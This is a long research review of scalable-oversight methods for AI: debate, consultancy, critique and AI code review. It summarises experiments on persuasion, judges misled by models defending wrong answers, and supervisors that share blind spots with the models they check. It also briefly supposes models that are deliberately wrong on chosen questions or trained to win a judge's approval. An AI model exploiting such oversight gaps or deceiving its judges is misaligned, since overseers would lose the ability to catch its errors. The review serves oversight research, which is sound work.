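Early evidence on persuasion was fairly reassuring. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues reported how short political messages written by 24 language models affected almost 26,000 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but with sharply diminishing returns. Most of their advantage came from writing coherent text that stayed on topic, which the best models already did almost every time, so further growth in size seemed likely to add little.

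Two years later, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

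The earlier and later results are compatible because one study tested single messages and the other tested conversations. A single message limits every model to the same short space. In a conversation, a model can immediately answer each objection with more facts than a person could type. Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI advantage to this speed and volume. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to replies of human speed and length.

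*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that how much AI persuades people depends heavily on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that reached down to zero. Campaign advertising has a similarly small effect on opinions of a candidate. A single open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

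A debate judge is closer to the person in the open conversation, because the judge reads arguments made directly on the question and has to reach a verdict. The weak effect of covert persuasion is therefore little reassurance about debate. But a debate also has an equally able opponent who answers back, which neither persuasion study tested. Consultancy has no such opponent, so it is more exposed to persuasion.

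Assumption 3, that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, is the one that could fail. If a model persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, the side with the right answer benefits only if more good information exists for it, or if the judge can tell good information from bad. A stronger model arguing for a wrong answer could produce more plausible detail than a judge has time to check. Khan and colleagues limited the length of each debater's speeches, so their result may hold up better in debates with the same limit than in those without one.

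### What caused the changes

Four causes explain most of the changes in earlier safety findings as models grew: the models' ability passed a threshold, training methods changed, the test became too easy, or the measured quantity was a poor proxy for the one people cared about.

| Early finding | Latest state | Main causes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models are less truthful on TruthfulQA | Reversed by 2025 | Training changed, then the test became too easy | 6: the strong model represents the right answer |
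| Larger models fail certain simple tasks | Mostly reversed by 2025, with new cases since | Ability passed a threshold | 1: the judge can check |
| Larger models agree more with users | Depends on the behaviour and the training | Training changed, and one score mixed two behaviours | 4: no training to win over the judge |
| Larger models' written reasoning is less faithful | Unsettled | Poor stand-in, and training changed | 7: same behaviour in tests and in use |
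| Persuasion gains little from model size | Did not carry over to conversations | Poor stand-in | 3: truth is easier to defend |

Each of these causes could also change oversight findings. If a critic helps only once it outperforms the judge, a finding that today's critics don't help may change suddenly as critics improve. The main risk to results from debaters that researchers have only prompted is a change in training. Testing a larger model trained in the same way would not show what happens when debaters are trained to win a judge's approval.

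A test can also become too easy for an oversight method. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges who had not read the story scored nearly as high after a debate as people who could read it were estimated to score. Better debaters could hardly raise that score, so a flat result with the next generation of models would not show that debate had stopped improving. The experiment hid the story from judges to imitate a gap in ability between them and the debaters, and larger experiments of the same design cannot show how well hiding the story imitates that gap.

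### Why these cases give no rate of reversal

Applying the share of reversals in the table to oversight findings would be misleading, because researchers have more reason to publish a surprising reversal than a repeat of a known result. Suppose 10 of 100 early findings reverse. If researchers publish all 10 reversals but only 10 of the 90 cases in which the finding held, half of the published follow-ups will report a reversal, although the true rate is 10%.

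Some early findings have held, including reward over-optimization, in which heavy training on a judge's approval eventually lowers the real quality of answers. Papers confirming that a finding still holds are less common than papers reporting a change.

The original studies were selective too. The contest rewarded tasks because they showed a downward trend on the models then available, so some of those trends were likely to weaken on new models because of selection alone. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that small models beat large ones by 66.1% to 41.5% on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. Those 115 were picked because small models did better on them, so the gap would probably shrink on a fresh set of similar problems.

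The evidence is also biased in the other direction. Researchers tend to stop running a test once models do well on it, so they may not notice if later models do badly on it again.

Even a complete record would need a clear definition of reversal. Wei and colleagues' results show reversals on seven of eleven tasks if the performance curve only has to turn upwards at the largest PaLM model or rise throughout. But McKenzie and colleagues report that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on four of those seven tasks. If a reversal means that the largest model beats the smallest, at most three tasks qualify.

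## Debate and consultancy when the judge sees the same evidence

Debaters can help a judge by passing on facts the judge lacks or by helping the judge check the reasoning about facts everyone has. In a dispute over an accident report, one debater might quote a page the judge has not read. If everyone has read every page, a debater might still show that the other side's timeline is impossible.

A capability jump threatens debate's ability to improve checking more than its ability to pass on facts. Better checking requires a judge who can follow the point that decides the verdict (assumption 1), and stronger models will make more points that the judge cannot follow. Passing on facts requires a model that knows something the judge does not (assumption 2), and stronger models will know more. Most of the encouraging results on debate come from experiments with hidden information, so they are better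 evidence that debate passes on facts than that it improves checking.

### Evidence and argument

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) separated the evidence in a debate from the arguments. The questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and each had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Freelance writers argued for each answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short passages in support. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose an answer, working in turn with the story alone, with the story and the passages, and with the story, the passages and the arguments.

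The passages made the workers more accurate, but the arguments did not. Accuracy was highest when workers had the passages and no arguments. Workers who said in a later survey that they had read the passages had been more accurate, while reading the arguments made no difference.

The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added written counter-arguments, kept the better-performing half of the 32 judges it tried out, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. When judges saw only the story and the passages, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. The differences were not statistically significant. Reviewers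 gave the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, so weak writing does not explain the result.

In these two experiments, argument added nothing to the passages the writers had picked. The experiments do not show that debate as a whole is useless, because judges in the comparison condition already had those passages.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave the judge no direct access to the story. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them student debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, one person had twice the space to argue for an answer picked at random.

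Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies. They nearly always started with no opinion, so without help they would have scored about 50%. Because some questions were arguable, Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score at about 92.5%.

Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). Consultants quoted more per round than two debaters together, and their sessions lasted longer. The benefit of having an opponent therefore wasn't just that judges saw more text. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the evidence that the other side leaves out.

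Debate therefore seems to have helped by changing which evidence reached the judge. That benefit should continue with stronger debaters, as long as the decisive evidence fits into a quotation the judge can understand. But the comparison with consultancy is fairly weak evidence. The ten-point difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after the first debates, when some of the participants had changed.

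### Taking the hidden text away

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether debate needs hidden information. In three of their nine tasks, the judge could not see the article the debaters had. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge and the debaters had the same text, and in the last they all saw the same images. Each task had 128 questions with two possible answers. The debaters were all Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models of different strength served as judges.

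| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, article hidden | Debate compared with the judge alone, same text for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate helped every judge except the weakest when the judge couldn't see the article. When the judge had the same text as the debaters, debate helped only GPT-3.5, and that result (p = 0.037) is weak evidence given the number of comparisons. Gemini Pro 1.5 did better answering alone than judging a debate between two copies of itself. On the image task, debate made no significant difference.

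Even on the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article. Debate conveys information less well than the source does, so a developer who can give the judge the source should do so. Debate is mainly useful for material that is too long or too difficult for the judge to read.

Kenton and colleagues also cut the debates from three rounds to one, with no significant effect on accuracy. In a single round, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can answer the other. If debate worked mainly by exposing flaws in an opponent's reasoning, removing every rebuttal should have lowered accuracy somewhat. Kenton and colleagues caution that models trained to debate might make better use of later rounds.

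*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers some support for that caution. It compares debate with a useful baseline called "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments from two consultants who defend different answers without responding to each other. With one round, the two formats look identical to the judge, and before training they led to equally accurate verdicts. After training, verdicts were more accurate with models trained to debate than with models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent can apparently improve a model's arguments even when the final text contains no rebuttal.

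The judges may be partly responsible for the poor result when no text was hidden. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models, because developers train and test them mostly on answering questions directly. If so, training models to judge might produce a gain. But this does not explain why the same judges gained when the article was hidden. Differences in knowledge between debaters and judges fit both results, as well as the later finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps only where the critic can classify answers better than the judge.

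### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges for their COVID-19 experiment, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, because few people outside the laboratory start from a neutral position. The judges assessed 121 claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants.

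Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptical ones. Final accuracy among mainstream judges was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

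Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from helping judges keep answers that were already correct. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. An opponent who answers back seems to make it harder to talk people out of something true.

In this experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o reference sources for each claim, so the debaters again had evidence that the judges started without. The experiment therefore does not show that debate improves checking. The team also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so the result for human judges is based on COVID-19 claims alone.

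In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues gave the debaters no documents. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds of at most 100 words. About half the human judges began with a mistaken general view of the topic.

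Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a consultant. The study divides its 507 human judgments among five conditions, and the percentages are consistent with only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance.

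The 16-point rise also probably overstates the effect. The group started at 41.3%, and guessing afresh after the debate would give an average of 50%, so its score could have risen by almost nine points without any help from the debate. Two other groups in the study started nearer to 50%. One went from 52.0% to 63.0% after its members had read a debate but before they discussed it. The other went from 50.6% to 58.4%, although its final question was about a related claim that the debaters had not discussed. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but given all three groups, around ten points is a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen.

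GPT-5.2 was the only model judge to improve significantly with the same debates. Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 91.8% to 91.3%, and GPT-4o from 86.4% to 84.9%. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned the relevant facts in training, so they learned little from the debates. The human judges, who did not know the facts, did improve. Nobody hid a document in this experiment, but the debaters could still draw on knowledge that Claude had learned and the human judges lacked.

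The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates, which lack of room for improvement cannot explain. Evidently, a weak judge can switch from correct answers to wrong ones after reading arguments it cannot assess.

Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a mistaken general view, to imitate the misinformed people. Results varied widely among judges given this view. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the models had instructions both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if a debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the view may have been following instructions.

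### The choice of baseline

Debate's advantage usually appears larger over assigned consultancy than over a judge working alone, because many judges believe consultants who have to defend wrong answers. Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in a consultancy. But in everyday use, no experimenter has assigned the model a wrong answer to defend.

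In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should let the consultant choose its answer and train it to be as convincing as possible. Let *c*₁ be how convincing the judge finds the best case for the right answer, and *c*₂ how convincing the judge finds the best case for the wrong one. A consultant that knows both values and wants approval will choose the right answer whenever *c*₁ is greater than *c*₂. Assigned consultancy also needs *c*₁ to be greater than *c*₂, but it only makes the judge more accurate than chance, because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time.

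A model that chooses which answer to defend can also reason before it commits to one. If a question depends on a long calculation, a debater assigned a side has little reason to do the calculation honestly, since it may lead to the other side's answer. An open consultant can calculate first and then argue for the result. Roger gave a 70% probability that trained open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on questions about a hidden story.

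The argument depends on the truth being more convincing than falsehood. If the judge finds both cases equally convincing, an open consultant that wants to mislead can choose the wrong answer every time, whereas assigning the consultant's answer at random still gives the judge 50% accuracy. Roger replies that nobody should consult an AI on such a question. That is reasonable if the judge can recognise these questions, but doing so would already take a good understanding of the subject, and a stronger model would probably make both cases equally convincing on more questions.

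One commenter on Roger's post objected that a non-expert might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational and, on another occasion, a proof that it is irrational, but would have to choose if shown both together. Another, who had worked on the assigned design, agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline but thought the fair comparison was with open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and an opponent attacks it. Supervisors would also concentrate on cases where the model might be wrong, and in those cases the odds that it is right could again be close to 50/50.

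Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate, but with prompted models rather than the training Roger had in mind. The model chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of the model's wrong choices, but also more of its right ones.

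Open consultancy therefore beat open debate on overall accuracy when an article was hidden. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, and weaker judges did better under open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues first published lower scores for open consultancy. After Roger questioned the figures, they found an error in their code and revised the scores upwards.

The COVID-19 data show how much the baseline can matter. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and in about 37% when it did not. If those rates held for a consultant that was right more often, judges' accuracy would rise as follows.

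| Share of consultant's answers that are right | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Share of wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 63% |
| 70% | 70% | 63% |
| 90% | 79% | 63% |

Judges scored 70.1% after debates, so a consultant that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate. A consultant that was right more often would have done better than debate, although the judge would still have accepted 63% of its wrong answers. This estimate is rough, because a consultant that chooses freely will tend to be wrong on the harder questions, where judges may be easier to mislead.

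A developer who wants as many right answers as possible from an honest model may therefore find open consultancy hard to beat, and harder with each generation of models. Recchia and colleagues wrote in *Confirmation bias* that they knew of no published test in which another oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model. If the developer wants to catch the model when it is wrong, the evidence favours debate, and the score to compare is the false approval rate.

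### When the judge knows the model's answer

In open consultancy, the judge also learns what the model believes. Recchia and colleagues studied what people do with that knowledge. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, the participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

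Reading GPT-4's answer and doing their own research each made participants more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Some of this was rational, because it makes sense to trust a usually reliable source somewhat more after a search turns up nothing against it. But the participants often lacked the knowledge to recognise a contradiction, so finding none was weak evidence. Their research did help somewhat, as their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right.

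Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the suggestions, so it may have lacked the knowledge to point people to its own mistakes.

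Giving people arguments for both sides worked better in a smaller experiment with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5. In the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, participants who read a case for each answer before talking to the model scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not, although the main test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. The benefit was clear only for questions the model had got wrong, which is also where hearing the other side helped most in Kenton and colleagues' open debates. Participants who had read both cases also moved less towards the model's answer.

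Whether a judge knows which answer an AI prefers affects how far the human results on debate will carry over to actual use. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no opinion and did not know which answer an AI preferred, but a supervisor in a company will often know or guess. As models improve, deferring to them will be right more often, and supervisors will see fewer mistakes that could help them learn when to doubt a model.

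### What a wider gap would change

Models' skill at defending wrong answers has changed more with capability than anything else in these results. Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a consultant in 2023. It misled human judges in only 13% of the sessions in which it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants. GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. Khan and colleagues likewise found that more persuasive AI consultants made judges less accurate. AI systems have outdone expert humans in recent persuasion experiments, so the 13% figure is out of date, and even 40% may be too low for a current model.

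A stronger consultant that chooses its own answers would be wrong less often but more convincing when wrong. Suppose one model is wrong 20% of the time and the judge accepts half of its errors, so 10% of its answers are accepted errors. If its successor is wrong 5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its errors, that share falls to 4.5%. The user is better off even though the judge has become much worse at catching mistakes. The user can't rely on this benefit if the model is deliberately wrong on selected questions, because its overall accuracy then doesn't predict its accuracy on those questions.

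The evidence that more skilled debaters help the judge comes mainly from tasks where the judge can't see the text. Judges were right in 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4 and 84% of debates between people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters of varying strength and found that stronger ones made the judge somewhat more accurate when the article was hidden from the judge. When everyone had the same text, the choice of debater made little difference. The debater with the right answer had an advantage on every kind of task, but without hidden text this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's strength. The more encouraging trend that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend on hiding the story from the judge.

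Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is moderate. A judge as able as the debaters has nothing to learn from them, and a much weaker one cannot follow them. The model judges in Kenton and colleagues' tasks without hidden text fit this pattern. If the pattern is general, a fixed judge could gain from debate for a generation or two, then stop gaining as the debaters became too capable for it to follow.

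Human judges fit this pattern less well. In Carro and colleagues' study, they presumably had the widest gap to the debaters, yet they improved, possibly because the gap was mostly in knowledge. A person who has never heard of mirror life can still understand a 100-word argument about it, while a small model may have trouble using even a clear argument. If so, the same people judging a debate about an advanced proof might fail as badly as Gemma-3-4B did.

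Results from model judges are therefore a poor substitute for results from people, and they also depend on how the model is prompted. Rahman and colleagues found that their model judges scored 69.8% after debates by default and 78.5% when instructed to imitate particular people. That 8.7-point difference is larger than the difference debate made to the human judges' scores.

A superhuman model would both have more information than its judge and reason better. If it predicts that a bridge will fail because of a wrong figure on page 800 of the design documents, a debater can quote the figure and an engineer can check it. If the prediction instead depends on a chain of physical reasoning that no engineer can follow, quoting does not help, and neither does an opponent whose rebuttal is equally hard to follow. Michael and colleagues think such debates might end in a stalemate and hope that judges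 would then remain uncertain. Their results give that hope only limited support, because when their judges were at least 95% confident after a debate between people, they were right only 88% of the time.

The finding that debate helps a judge who lacks information survives if the judge can verify and understand the decisive evidence. It is not yet known whether debate will help judges check reasoning once models are more capable, because the gain is small or absent even with today's models. The missing test would use hard questions and human judges, with everyone seeing the same evidence. It would compare debate with open consultancy, double consultancy and the judge alone, and report false approvals for each. Repeating it with stronger debaters and the same judges would show whether any gain shrinks as the arguments become harder to follow.

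## Critique, and whether supervisor and model share blind spots

A critic has a simpler job than a debater because it only has to point out a flaw in an answer, such as a case that a program doesn't handle. The judge can then check that one point. Researchers hope critique will keep working as models improve, because finding a flaw is often easier than avoiding it, and checking a reported flaw is easier still.

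Suppose a logic puzzle sets 50 conditions on 30 yes-or-no variables, and a model proposes values that should satisfy them all. Finding such values may take a long search, but finding a condition that the proposal breaks takes at most 50 checks. If a critic reports a broken condition, confirming it takes one check.

Critique loses its advantage when a flaw is as hard to assess as the answer itself. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging such a plan may raise complex economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions.

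Critique also depends on assumption 5, that the supervisor and the model it supervises make different mistakes. If a model doesn't know that a function fails on empty lists, it may write the bug and then miss it when critiquing the code.

### Early critics of summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, with or without eight critiques from a model. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw and tried to hide it, people found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

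Reviewers did not simply accept the model's suggestions. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reported flaws valid when reviewers had the model's help, and 73% when they worked without it.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaw that people could find, compared with over 30% of the best models'. The larger models were also better at criticising their own summaries, and this ability grew faster than the difficulty of criticising them. The researchers saw no strong reason to consider the trend fundamental, and did not know whether it would continue after reinforcement learning. People decided which summaries were flawed, so the count left out any flaw that both they and the critic missed.

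The same study compared the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it describes. The researchers chose between two of a model's answers using either the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer had flaws or the flaws it could describe to a person. For summaries, the yes-or-no judgement picked better answers, and this advantage did not shrink as models grew. The models may therefore have noticed problems they did not put into words, which a judge could not check. But the yes-or-no judgement may also have used cues that are not flaws, such as the writing style of a careless author. On addition and reading-comprehension problems, the written critiques worked better.

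Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they knew where the flaws were. The critic caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

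The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critics that reported more problems caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone, and found about as many real ones.

Training a model to criticise made it much better at finding bugs. McAleese and colleagues roughly extrapolated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times the pretraining compute to match the trained critic at catching inserted bugs. A poor result from a model that researchers have only prompted to criticise may therefore be a weak guide to how the next generation will perform, if its developer trains it as a critic.

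### AI code reviewers in 2025 and 2026

The early experiments used short pieces of code. AI reviewers now work on pull requests, proposed changes to a shared codebase that can affect many files. OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it reviews every pull request inside the company. It found more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run the code.

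Three benchmarks from 2026 measured how much such reviewers catch, with very different results:

- *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers raise the same issues as human reviewers. The systems it tested, including Claude Code and Codex, identified about 40% of them.
- *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) used 1,800 reviews with bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change, and 64.2% of those they found afterwards.
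- *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested for known defects, and the best systems detected about a third. These systems could not run code.

The benchmarks count different things, so the figures do not form a trend. The AI reviewers' drop from 79.6% to 64.2% is more informative, because the lower figure is for bugs that people had missed in review and that were found only afterwards. People and models may share blind spots, or these bugs may be harder for everyone.

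User satisfaction is a poor guide to what a reviewer misses. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to OpenAI's reviewer were positive, but that figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

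All three benchmarks also depend on bugs that somebody found, so they cannot measure how often an AI reviewer misses bugs that nobody has found. Those bugs matter most when a model is more capable than its supervisors.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested critics with weaker models as judges and no hidden information. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with answers that software could check. A strong model wrote a solution, then acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the solution and why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy.

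The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers the judge identifies with the share of its "wrong" verdicts that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for right answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (solver / judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
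|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, so gains across the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. In those pairs, the false approval rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. This is the improvement a developer most needs in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

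Elasky and colleagues explain the results by arguing that critique helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the unaided judge and the judge checks the critique instead of repeating it. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was better than the judge by less than a point or not at all. Both judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critique. The other three judges had checked the answer in 78–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

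In all five pairs, models were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60–74% of problems correctly but judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. This was true even where the judge gained nothing from critique. How much better the critic was at checking than at solving did not predict whether critique would help, so a forecaster should compare the critic with the judge instead.

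Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed in 94–99% of cases with judges who saw the full debate. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain. For a one-off judgement, a developer can therefore use a single critique instead of a longer debate. The result may not apply to critics trained against a judge.

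Judges who gained from the critic ended up about as accurate as the critic, within three points of macro-F1, so the critic's ability limited the judge's. The critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers rather than inventing flaws. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, since the critic and the solver were the same model.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the data cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so their greater general ability might explain the gains.

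The finding survives if the critic is better than the judge at the intended kind of problem and the judge checks the critiques it reads. A developer can measure both in advance on problems with known answers. If the judge stays the same, a stronger critic makes the first condition easier to meet but may make the second harder, because it will report subtler flaws.

### How two reviewers come to miss the same flaw

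Many AI reviewers check work from their own model or product. Trębacz describes the code writer and the reviewer at OpenAI as parts of the same Codex model. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found 248,641 pull requests with at least one AI review. A reviewer belonged to the same product family as the author in 208,145 of them and to a different one in 45,269, with some counted in both groups.

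The cost of similar reviewers can be calculated. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses are correlated, the share is larger. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

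Both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% of flaws, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Out of 100 flaws, the first reviewer misses 20, and the second catches 8 of those instead of the 16 it would catch if the misses were independent.

When both reviewers have the same error rate p, the second catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of what the first misses.

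| Each reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |

Halving the error rate cuts shared misses from 12% to 5.5%, while halving the correlation cuts them only to 8%. If the next generation of reviewers makes half as many errors but the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, shared misses fall from 12% to 8.2%, so the code gets safer. However, the second reviewer then catches only 18% of what the first one misses, down from 40%.

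### Whether models' mistakes are becoming more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond what chance and accuracy would produce:

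Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike.

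Nine judge models also marked other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

In a third experiment, Goel and colleagues found that weak-to-strong training helped less when the strong model and its weak supervisor made similar mistakes. All three results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the problem, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

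*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

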